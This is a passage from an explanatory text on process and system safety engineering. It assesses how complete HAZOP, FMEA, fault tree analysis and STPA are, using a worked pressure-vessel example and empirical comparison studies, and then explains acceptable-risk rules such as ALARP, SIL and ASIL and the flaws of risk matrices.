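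The 35% probably understates what HAZOP can do. The team had to work before anyone had written the operating procedures, and in a batch plant, what counts as normal changes with every step. The 99% is an overestimate, because the total includes only the hazards this project had found by the time the plant started up. Taylor and colleagues say that the real test would take several years of operation.

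During the final checks, the engineers realised that a single failure in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had already noted the problem in general terms, but the note was ambiguous and some partial fixes had made it seem less urgent, so nobody finished dealing with it.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the hazards identified by two contractors that the UK Ministry of Defence had hired to develop competing designs for the same equipment, to be fitted to a land vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and put in similar effort. Independent auditors then matched up the two hazard logs. Halfway through, one contractor had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, but only 22 appeared on both lists. At the end, they had listed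 40 and 41, with 35 in common. Excessive vibration was on only one contractor's list, and inadequate ventilation was only on the other's.

The overlap allows an estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals: they tag one catch, release it, and see how many tagged animals turn up in the next. If the teams found *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>2</sub> hazards, with *N*<sub>12</sub> in common, the estimated total is

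*N* = *N*<sub>1</sub> × *N*<sub>2</sub> / *N*<sub>12</sub>

At the halfway point this gives 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards, when the teams had found 56 between them. At the end it gives 40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 46.9, when they had found 46, so about one hazard was still missing.

That last figure is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the teams searched independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Obvious hazards appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, so they probably missed similar hazards. Different auditors did the matching at each stage, which may explain some of the improvement. Real differences between the designs also accounted for some of the disagreement.

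Caseley and colleagues report that in earlier experiments by Suokas, HAZOP identified 89% of the hazards within its scope that the methods had found between them, but only 71% of those in accident reports. Analysts' experience did not reliably predict how many hazards they would find, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged which contributing factors HAZOP and three other methods would have identified beforehand. The result was 55% of factors overall, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to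 identify. Nobody ran the analyses, and judges who know how an accident happened may find its causes easier to foresee than a real team would.

How well a HAZOP works also depends on how a company carries it out. A large majority of the ten offshore operators surveyed by Rushton and colleagues had altered the industry's standard procedure in their own ways. The operators varied in how thoroughly they examined start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which tend to be more dangerous than steady running. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, reports that in its experience a competent team finds nearly all the major accident scenarios if it has accurate drawings and also examines these phases of operation. It says most misses occur because the client declined to examine those phases. The firm sells HAZOPs, so its claim needs independent support. The Danish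 results support it, because the analysts found most of what that HAZOP had missed once they went through the operating procedure.

Later reviews suggest that the problems have persisted. *Multi-level Failure, Causality and Hazard Insights via Knowledge Based Systems* (Németh and Cameron, 2018) summarises a 2015 critique by Baybutt, who found weaknesses, many of them familiar for decades, in how teams work, interpret the design's intent and use guide words. The paper also cites a study of 100 major industrial losses between 1996 and 2015, which linked hazard analysis to 28% of the failures that did not involve the mechanical integrity of equipment. In that study, hazard analysis included deciding how dependable the protections had to be, so the 28% is not a rate of missed hazards.

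This evidence is thin for such a widely used method. The measurements come from a handful of projects, most of them in the 1980s. In 1988 Suokas complained in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* that critics called safety analyses incomplete with little scientific evaluation to support that criticism.

### Stating hazards as system states

Many of the missed hazards counted in these studies would be causes under the definition used for the heated vessel. The circuit failure that could open the kettle's bottom valve is a cause, and the hazard is an uncontrolled release of methanol, which Taylor and colleagues name as the plant's primary risk. On this reading, the team already knew the hazard but failed to deal with one of its causes.

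Leveson and Thomas build their method around this distinction. They recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, each a state of the whole system and labelled with the losses it can lead to. With a list this short, a reviewer can check whether each hazard can lead to a loss and whether any other state could lead to each loss. This check is impractical for a list of 200 entries, especially one that mixes states of the plant with broken components. Analysts can divide the hazards into more detailed ones later.

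For the vessel, the loss is death or injury to someone nearby. The vessel can only hurt people through the energy and materials it contains, namely pressure, heat, electricity and the liquid itself. That suggests four hazards:

- The pressure exceeds 12 bar.
- The wall is too weak for the pressure it holds.
- Hot vapour or liquid reaches a place where people are.
- Metal that people can touch is electrically live or hot enough to burn.

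The last of these is missing from the earlier argument for the vessel, and questions about pressure and flow were unlikely to lead to it. The low liquid level from the HAZOP now appears as one cause of a weak wall.

This list gives a reviewer something specific to dispute, which a bare assurance that the team has identified all credible hazards does not. But part of its value depends on the wording. "The vessel injures someone" would be a complete list with a single entry, but it would not help the designers. More specific entries are more useful, but they also make the list easier to get wrong. At the distillation plant, the main documented risks were releases of methanol and other chemicals, a burst vessel and splashes of residue. The jet of hot water fits none of these, although "the operator comes into contact with hot or harmful liquid" would have covered it.

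The check also depends on knowing what harms people. For much of the twentieth century, engineers insulated hot pipes and vessels with asbestos. An analyst who did not know that the fibres cause cancer could have traced every known loss back to its hazards and still have left out exposure to asbestos. Leveson and Thomas accept that later steps of an analysis may uncover new hazards, and they tell analysts to add these to the list.

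Most of the remaining doubt is now about premise 2, because a known hazard with an unknown cause can still kill. How serious an unknown cause is depends on the protection. The relief valve opens regardless of why the pressure rose, so it also protects against many causes that nobody thought of. A weak wall has no equivalent safeguard, so overlooking a cause of weakness is more serious.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other traditional tools look for failures and deviations, and so rest on an incomplete idea of why accidents happen. A team that compares a plant with its designers' intentions has little reason to notice that the intentions are wrong. This criticism, too, is mainly about causes. Any airliner's list of hazards would include leaving the runway, but in the Moscow landing it was hard to foresee that a correctly working lock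 could contribute to that hazard.

### Why the search is manageable

Conventional control systems have fixed functions, which helps limit the search for hazards. The vessel's controller will do the same job next year unless someone changes its program, so an analyst can list its functions and ask what happens if each one is lost, wrong or unwanted.

The physics is also well understood. Mass and energy are conserved, so a disturbance inside a vessel has to change its pressure, temperature, level or composition. Taylor and colleagues argue that HAZOP's list of disturbances is complete for any plant that matches the analysts' model of its mass and energy. The analysts then have to search only for things the model leaves out. At the distillation plant these included liquid trapped in pipes, the energy that liquid has because of its height, and a residue that unexpectedly foamed. Taylor (1981),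 in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, says that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated, and a physical model makes that possible.

The system's surroundings are also limited. The vessel stands in one room, and its safety case specifies the building. A railway signal or a reactor trip has a known site and a short list of things connected to it. The plant boundary still needs careful checking, because Taylor and colleagues found that components and hazards there were especially easy to omit. Road vehicles are harder to analyse because their surroundings vary, which is why ISO 26262 needs so many combinations of malfunction and situation.

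Finally, engineers have been heating liquids under pressure for more than two centuries, and many of the accidents are on record. Stevens and Humphreys (1992) use such records to test a finished list of hazards. They compare the losses expected from the identified accidents with the losses industry has actually suffered. If the expected losses are much lower than the actual losses, the analysts have probably missed something. The test is weakest for the rare disasters that matter most. Rushton and colleagues point out that about fifteen years of satisfactory running is not enough to show that a plant is free from the risk of one.

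## Tracing the causes of each hazard

Premise 2 is that the analysts have found the causes of each hazard. They have three main methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they work out what would happen if each part of the system failed. In fault tree analysis, they start with the hazard and work back to the events that could produce it. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they study the commands that pass between people, software and equipment, and ask when each command could be dangerous. The heated vessel's main hazard, pressure above 12 bar, is simple enough to analyse with all three methods.

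### From the parts up to the hazard

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe FMEA in five steps. The analysts divide the system into components and write down what each one is for. They list the ways it can fail, with the causes and effects of each failure, then score the risks and choose countermeasures. For the vessel, the list might begin like this:

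| Component | Failure mode | Effect | What still limits the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's sensor | Reads low | The controller keeps heating and the pressure rises | Trip, relief valve |
| Controller's output | Sticks at full heat | The pressure rises | Trip, relief valve |
| Trip's sensor | Reads low | None in normal running, but the trip will act late or not at all | Controller, relief valve |
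| Trip's switch | Contacts weld together | None in normal running, but the trip cannot cut the heat | Controller, relief valve |
| Relief valve | Sticks shut | None in normal running, but the valve cannot release vapour | Controller, trip |

The last column is never empty, so no single failure on the list can push the pressure above 12 bar. FMEA is best at checking for such failures. Three of the five failures have no effect in normal running, so they stay hidden until somebody tests the device or it has to operate. This is a good reason for the yearly tests in the vessel's safety case.

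To rank the failures, analysts score each one from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 125. This method is crude because it can give very different failures the same number. A catastrophic failure that is very rare and fairly hard to detect scores 20 (5 × 1 × 4), and so does a common, undetectable failure with no impact (1 × 4 × 5). Sulaman and colleagues, who analyzed a car's collision avoidance system, acknowledge that the number can mislead. They gave an attacker impersonating a measuring device a score of only 15, although the attack could make the system unsafe.

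A more serious limitation is that FMEA deals with one failure at a time. The pressure passes 12 bar only if three things go wrong together, and no row in this table describes that combination. A list of components also leaves out other possible causes, such as the gauge in the technician's toolbox or an operator typing in a target of 13 bar.

### From the hazard down to its causes

A fault tree shows how events can combine to cause a hazard. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The analyst writes the hazard at the top and identifies the events that could directly cause it, joining them with an AND gate if they must happen together or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst then does the same for each event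 until only basic events that need no further explanation remain.

For the vessel, a small tree looks like this:

- **The pressure exceeds 12 bar** (AND)
  - **Heating drives the pressure up** (OR)
    - *A1:* the controller's sensor reads low
    - *A2:* the controller's output sticks at full heat
    - *A3:* the operator enters a target of 13 bar
  - **The trip does not cut the heat** (OR)
    - *B1:* the trip's sensor reads low
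    - *B2:* the contacts in the trip's switch weld together
    - *B3:* a programmer has set the threshold to 100 bar
  - **The relief valve does not release the vapour** (OR)
    - *C1:* the valve sticks shut
    - *C2:* someone has left a cap on the relief pipe

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the hazard. It is minimal if removing any event from it would prevent the hazard. Here each minimal cut set contains one *A*, one *B* and one *C*, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 of them. Analysts find them by treating the tree as algebra, with addition for OR and multiplication for AND:

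(*A1* + *A2* + *A3*) × (*B1* + *B2* + *B3*) × (*C1* + *C2*)

Now suppose that the technician calibrates both sensors with the same faulty gauge, which reads 5 bar low. The controller will then hold the vessel at 13 bar while displaying 8, and the trip will not act until 15. If *G* stands for the faulty gauge, it belongs under both of the first two gates:

(*A1* + *A2* + *A3* + *G*) × (*B1* + *B2* + *B3* + *G*) × (*C1* + *C2*)

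Multiplying this out gives 32 combinations, but 12 of them contain an unnecessary event. For example, *G* with *B2* and *C1* is not minimal, because *G* and *C1* are enough. That leaves 20 minimal cut sets: the original 18 and two new ones, *G* with *C1* and *G* with *C2*. The new ones require two events each instead of three, so they deserve attention first. If the workshop also uses this gauge to set the relief valve, *G* becomes a cut set by itself, and one bad gauge defeats all three devices, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

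The algebra helps only if the analyst has thought to include the gauge in the tree. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) points out that the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a standard manual, has its own pressure-vessel example, and that several later authors have redrawn its tree. His group also drew one, after analysing the causes and effects in the vessel's control loops, and he considers it "obviously 'more complete'" than the others. He is judging his own group's work, but the range of versions shows how much a tree depends on the person who draws it, even for a simple plant that experts have studied for decades.

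Engineers can also generate fault trees by computer. *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015), a joint study by Boeing and an Italian research institute, describes fault trees generated from formal models of five brake designs. This method should reduce logical errors, but the tree will omit any event that is missing from the model.

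### From commands to accidents

STPA rests on an accident model called STAMP, which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed. In this model, a system is safe as long as its controls keep it within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure. An accident happens when those controls are inadequate, whether because a part broke, a requirement was wrong, a display was misleading or an employer rewarded haste. Leveson and Thomas describe this as treating safety as "a dynamic control problem rather than a failure prevention problem".

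An STPA begins with the losses and hazards, which the vessel's analysts have already listed. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between people and equipment. In the vessel's diagram, the operator gives the controller a target pressure and sees the controller's pressure reading on a screen. The controller commands the heater and receives pressure readings from its own sensor. The trip has a separate sensor and can cut the heater's power. A technician calibrates both sensors and can bypass the trip with a key during maintenance.

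The analysts then take each command in turn and look for four kinds of unsafe control action:

| | Controller's command to heat | Trip's command to cut the heat |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | No danger from pressure | The pressure has passed 10 bar |
| The command itself is unsafe | The pressure is already too high | No danger from pressure |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Heating starts before the technician has taken the cap off the relief pipe | Heat stored in the heater carries the pressure past 12 bar after the cut |
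| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Heating continues after the pressure reaches its target | The trip restores the heat as soon as the pressure falls, although the original fault remains |

Each entry leads to a requirement. The last one, for example, suggests that the trip should stay off until someone finds out why it acted.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the trip might fail to keep the heat off above 10 bar because a switch has welded, a cause already in the FMEA and the fault tree. Another scenario starts with the controller's sensor reading 5 bar low. When the pressure reaches 10 bar, the trip correctly cuts the heat, but the operator's screen shows 5 bar. The trip has been cutting the heat needlessly twice a week for months, so the operator assumes this is another false trip, borrows the technician's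 key and bypasses the trip. The controller then raises the true pressure towards 13 bar, and only the relief valve is left to stop it.

The FMEA table listed the trip as a working protection against a faulty controller sensor. In this scenario the trip works, but the sensor fault also leads the operator to disable it. Frequent unnecessary trips also do harm, because people stop believing the trip. A sensible new requirement is for the screen to show the trip's reading next to the controller's.

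A fault-tree analyst could have added "the operator bypasses the trip" under the second gate. But STPA makes the analyst more likely to consider the operator and the screen, because both are already in the diagram.

### Accidents in which every part works

In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson criticises FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP for treating an accident as a chain of failures. Such methods can miss accidents in which every part meets its specification. Leveson and Thomas trace the problem to dividing a system into parts, studying each one alone and combining the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and don't influence each other through feedback. They accept that older electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting these conditions, but argue that software has made systems too complex for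 this to remain true.

One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down its descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs detected the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The programmers had set the part of the software that read these sensors to start running early, to spread the processor's workload, so it received the false signals and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the ground.

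The best-known airliner case is the Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Two people died. As on the Tupolev in Moscow, software had kept the thrust reversers locked. Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, gives the conditions for unlocking them as a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. Leveson and Thomas, who appear to describe the same accident, explain that the wheels skimmed over the water, so they did not spin as the software required. The pilots could not override the lock, and the reversers deployed nine seconds after touchdown. An aircraft at 140 knots covers about 650 metres in that time.

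An FMEA of the reversers would have a row for "does not deploy", with causes such as a jammed actuator or a faulty sensor. Neither describes the Warsaw accident, where the sensors correctly reported that the conditions had not been met. A fault tree could include the event "the aircraft is on the runway but does not meet the conditions for having landed", because a basic event doesn't have to be a broken part, but an analyst looking for failures would probably stop at "sensor fails". In an STPA, the analyst has to consider when it would be dangerous for the software not to unlock the reversers. The obvious answer is during a landing, so the analyst then asks why the software might not recognise one.

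The Warsaw accident therefore supports Leveson's criticism of how people usually apply the older methods. It is weaker evidence that STPA would have prevented the crash, since an analyst who knows the outcome can easily write the right scenario. An analyst who wrote it beforehand would still have faced a difficult design decision, because looser conditions would have released the reversers sooner at Warsaw but also made it easier for them to deploy in the air. Choosing the conditions meant judging how lightly, and on how wet a runway, an airliner might reasonably land.

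Even critics of STPA's larger claims accept that the older methods have gaps. Ladkin says that FMEA and fault trees, as the aerospace industry commonly performs them, "all miss stuff". He cites a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. An intermittently faulty unit sent misleading spikes of data, the flight control computers treated them as valid, and the aircraft pitched without a command from the pilots, injuring people on board. The analysts had missed how the software would respond to this failure.

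### The wheel brake comparison

In 2014, Leveson and colleagues at MIT compared STPA with ARP4761, the established guidelines for aircraft safety assessment, by using STPA to analyse the airliner wheel brakes in ARP4761's worked example. They concluded that STPA identified hazards that the ARP4761 process omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations (quoted in Fabre's 2014 mailing-list post, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*).

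The two analyses produced different kinds of result. The ARP4761 process leads to reliability goals and evidence that the design meets them. For example, Leveson quotes a traditional requirement that the probability of unintended braking of all the wheels during take-off, once the aircraft is moving too fast to stop safely, must be below 5 in a billion per flight. To show that a design meets this requirement, engineers combine the failure rates of valves, computers and power supplies.

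An STPA of automatic brakes identifies unsafe commands and their possible causes. The software might brake during take-off, fail to brake after landing, brake too late, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed down. Possible causes include a pilot who believes the automatic brakes are on when they are off, and software that miscalculates the aircraft's speed because the wheels are sliding. Neither requires a broken part, so neither has a failure rate to put into the calculation. But a list of such scenarios cannot show that braking fails rarely enough, and the MIT team accepted that the later verification work would still be necessary.

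In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) drew the broad conclusion from the exercise that the ARP4761 process has limited effectiveness for modern, software-intensive aircraft. Matthew Squair, another contributor to the mailing list, objected that the team had only rerun a worked example. Ladkin replied that reworking an example is a standard way of comparing methods, but he was wary of generalising from the result.

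That caution is justified because a worked example is meant to teach a procedure, so it may leave out material that a manufacturer's own analysis would contain. Anyone who analyses the example second can also read the first analysis, and in this case the second analysts included the inventor of the method they were testing. Sulaman and colleagues note that people involved in STPA's development also carried out earlier comparisons between STPA and methods such as FMEA.

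The same kind of exercise has also revealed omissions in STPA results. According to Ladkin, in 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson applied Alloy, a formal modelling language, to an example from Leveson's own book and found problems that the STPA had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then started a third kind of analysis and found some that Jackson seemed to have missed. Ladkin says a common response to such papers is that any doctoral student can improve a method enough to do better on a chosen example. He thinks this misses the point, because if paper after paper shows the usual methods overlooking something, they probably do overlook things.

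### Experiments on the methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly assigned to three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods to identify software safety requirements, each on a different system, so the experiment produced nine group reports. The systems were a train's door control, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in a method before each two-hour task.

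| Average per task | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in the first row were statistically significant for every pair of methods. STPA also took significantly longer than the other two, so its lead over FMEA shrinks to about 10% when measured per minute of work. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

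The three averages in the first row add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner added together the requirements from the three methods without removing duplicates. The row therefore shows which method produced the longest list, not that the STPA groups missed 56% of the known requirements. It also doesn't show how much the lists overlapped or whether the extra requirements were important. The types in the second row came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Each average also comes from only three reports by students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis.

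Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of an impending collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, who had not seen the results, applied FMEA to the same documents. They estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

The STPA listed 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. According to the paper's text, STPA alone found 9, but its table of matches shows 11. The counts differ because two STPA entries each match two FMEA entries. If matching entries count once, there were 30 different hazards: both methods found 11, STPA alone found 11 and FMEA alone found 8. Many of them, such as a missing brake signal, are causes rather than hazards by the definition used for the vessel.

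The types of hazard were similar. Both methods found software errors, contrary to the claim that FMEA cannot. Of the hazards found by only one method, two involved interactions between components, and both came from STPA. Neither analysis found a human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do with the system. The clearest difference was in the causes. The STPA analyst listed them in more detail and more often included delayed or missing messages. FMEA had the advantage of a step for ranking risks, which STPA lacks.

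Each method had only one analyst, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the person. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had about five years in research. The STPA analyst also drafted the matching of the two lists, although the FMEA analyst reviewed it. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complemented each other, since neither found everything.

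Neither study supports the strongest claims for STPA. Leveson and Thomas write that in all of the many comparisons they know of, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But in the collision avoidance study, FMEA found eight things that STPA did not. The Stuttgart students took about a quarter longer with STPA than with FMEA, although experienced analysts might not take longer.

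### What the aviation specialists found

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) gives a more favourable assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the project, which brought together about 20 of its own specialists and experts from the European and Brazilian regulators (EASA and ANAC), the UN's civil aviation body (ICAO) and NASA. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard process. The organisers then told them about safety problems that had been found while these systems were in use.

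The participants had found real flaws in design, requirements and human interaction that independent teams had overlooked with existing methods. In a survey afterwards, all of them said STPA was better at identifying critical assumptions about automation and human behaviour. Most also believed it would have been more likely than current practice to catch the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. At least two-thirds agreed on every question.

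The participants were experienced and worked on real aircraft systems, which makes the result more relevant to industry than an experiment with students. But the main results are opinions, and the report does not give the number of known problems the participants found or missed. The choice of systems also made it unlikely that the standard process would do well, because problems that come to light in service have already got past the original analysis. A fairer test would also include systems on which the standard analysis had caught the serious problems, to see whether STPA caught them too.

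John Thomas, the first author, co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. They state that the findings are not FAA policy and that the agencies took no official positions. The project did not include a full certification. One practical obstacle was that an STPA team needs a qualified facilitator, typically someone with years of experience leading large STPA projects. The FAA also did not yet have enough experience to judge an STPA submitted by a manufacturer.

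### Using the methods together

The evidence favours adding STPA to the older methods when a system depends heavily on software or people's decisions, but it doesn't justify dropping FMEA or fault trees. None of the studies shows how much of the benefit comes from STPA itself, because almost any second analysis finds something new. For example, the two Ministry of Defence contractors both used HAZOP, yet each found hazards the other missed. A better experiment would give two teams the same FMEA, then have one add STPA and the other add a second, independent FMEA.

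Combining the methods is still useful in practice because their results can be checked against each other. Ladkin complains that the traditional methods have no reliable self-check, and argues that even a reasonably good one would improve on current practice. For the vessel, the analysts could check that the fault tree covers every dangerous failure in the FMEA and every loss scenario from the STPA. A missing item would mean that one of the analyses was incomplete or that the analysts had a reason for leaving it out, which they should write down. This check would not find items missing from all three analyses.

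In the scenario with the operator's key, such a check adds a new basic event, "the operator bypasses the trip", under the tree's gate for the trip. One of the new minimal cut sets contains this event, the controller's faulty sensor and a stuck relief valve. The faulty sensor makes the operator distrust the trip, so a bypass is much more likely once the sensor has failed. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these two events would therefore greatly understate the danger. Ranking the cut sets by size would not reveal it either, because this one has three events, like the original 18.

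## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Premise 3 is that each hazard has a justified risk target. Regulators and companies adopt a rule for how much danger a worker or a neighbour should have to accept, because engineers can't calculate that. Engineers can then calculate how dependable a protection must be to meet the target.

### Rules for acceptable risk

British regulators expect operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. An operator may stop reducing a risk only when the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a second relief valve for the heated vessel would cost £20,000 and lower the chance of a death by 4 in a million a year. Over 25 years it would prevent 0.0001 deaths on average, at a cost of £200 million per death prevented. The British government values preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the operator could leave the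 valve out. A £100 lock with the same effect would cost £1 million per death prevented, so the operator would have to fit it.

On its own, this rule would let a very dangerous plant keep running if every improvement were expensive enough. HSE therefore generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it.

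Dutch regulators rely more heavily on fixed limits, which Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, summarise. Imagine someone who stays at one spot near a chemical plant day and night. The yearly chance that an accident kills this person must not exceed 1 in 100,000 for an existing plant, or 1 in a million for a new one. A separate limit covers accidents that kill many people. The yearly frequency of accidents with *N* or more deaths must stay below

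10<sup>−3</sup> / *N*<sup>2</sup>

The acceptable frequency of an accident falls with the square of the number of people it kills, because the public particularly dislikes large disasters. An accident that kills ten people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred at most once in 10 million. The plant in the earlier example, which has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing a thousand people, exceeds this limit by a factor of 10,000. Operators who meet the limits must still reduce risk further where they reasonably can.

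Another rule, long required by French railways, is that a new system must be no less safe than the one it replaces. This avoids the need to agree on the value of a life, and passengers have in some sense already accepted the old level of risk. But the rule requires good records of the old system's accidents, provides no baseline for a technology with no predecessor, and can preserve a poor standard for decades.

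### A target for the vessel's trip

Suppose the vessel's owner accepts a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a death at the plant, and allots half of it to ruptures from excess pressure. If every such rupture kills one person, the tolerable rupture frequency is 5 in a million a year. The Dutch limits would allow that much risk to someone living beside an existing plant, but not beside a new one.

The controller fails in a way that drives the pressure up about 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The relief valve has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, so it fails to open on one occasion in a hundred. Without the trip, the vessel would rupture this often:

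0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year

That is 200 times the tolerable frequency. The trip has to make up the difference, so its PFD can be at most

0.000005 / 0.001 = 0.005

IEC 61508 grades protections by safety integrity level (SIL). The level depends on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) if a protection has to act once a year or less. If it acts more often or works continuously, the level depends on its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

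| SIL | PFD, for protections that act once a year or less | Dangerous failures per hour, for all others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

The trip acts about once in ten years, so it needs SIL 2. Designers meet the SIL 2 reliability target through their choice of parts, duplication and regular testing. The trip's software has no wear-out rate to measure, so the SIL instead determines how rigorously the team must develop and check it.

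The specification should state the maximum PFD of 0.005 as well as the SIL, because SIL 2 alone would allow a trip with a PFD of 0.008. The vessel would then rupture 8 times in a million years, which is too often.

The ordinary controller's 0.1 failures a year come to about 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> an hour, slightly too many to qualify for SIL 1. The calculation therefore doesn't require an especially reliable controller, but it assumes that the three devices fail independently, which the technician's faulty gauge has already put in doubt.

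### Cars and aircraft

Car makers grade each hazardous event by its severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1 to S3, where S3 covers life-threatening and fatal injuries. Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often drivers are in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability, from C1 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that analysts add the three numbers and convert the total into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only normal quality management.

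If the parking brake applies itself on a wet motorway, the crash could kill (S3) and few drivers could prevent it (C3). If an average driver is on a wet motorway at least once a month (E3), the total is 9 and the brake needs ASIL C. If the team decides that most drivers are on one only a few times a year (E2), the brake needs ASIL B.

Krisper notes that the standard's examples leave a gap between these two classes, so a situation that arises six times a year could go in either. Analysts may also measure exposure by share of driving time instead of how often the situation occurs, and the two measures can give different answers. He says that dropping from ASIL D to ASIL C halves the development effort, so a manufacturer with a borderline case has a strong reason to argue for the lower class.

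Aircraft makers classify each failure condition by severity alone, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how often the condition may occur. The usual limits per flight hour are 1 in 100,000 for a major condition, 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one and 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one, which would typically destroy the aircraft.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a risk budget based on past accidents. Regulators observed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and attributed about a tenth of these to failures of the aircraft's systems. That left one in ten million for all the systems together. They then assumed, without counting, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share.

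A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Leveson objects that nobody can verify a requirement of one failure in a billion hours except after a loss. Her example is the lithium-ion battery of the Boeing 787, which caught fire twice in the fleet's first 50,000 flight hours. Her slides give the target as both 10<sup>−9</sup> and once in 10 million hours, but two fires in 50,000 hours is 400 times even the looser rate. Manufacturers calculate the one-in-a-billion rate from the failure rates of parts rather than observing it, so it is only as accurate as the model they use.

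### Ranking errors in risk matrices

Many organisations skip the calculation and use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a priority in each cell. IEC 61508 includes an example with four classes, from class I (unacceptable) to class IV (acceptable). It gives sensible results for the vessel. A rupture that kills one person is "critical", which puts it in class I at 1 in 1,000 a year and in class III at 5 in a million a year. A class III risk is tolerable if reducing it further would cost more than the improvement is worth.

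Using a matrix to compare hazards can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one hazard would kill one person and has a yearly frequency of 11 in a million. The IEC example puts it in class II. Another would kill a hundred people and has a yearly frequency of 0.9 in a million. The example puts this one in class III, a lower priority, although its expected death toll is about eight times higher.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyses such errors mathematically. He finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks. If the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones, as they often are in a well-run plant, the matrix's rankings can be worse than random. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings,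 because they have to judge for themselves which category it belongs in.

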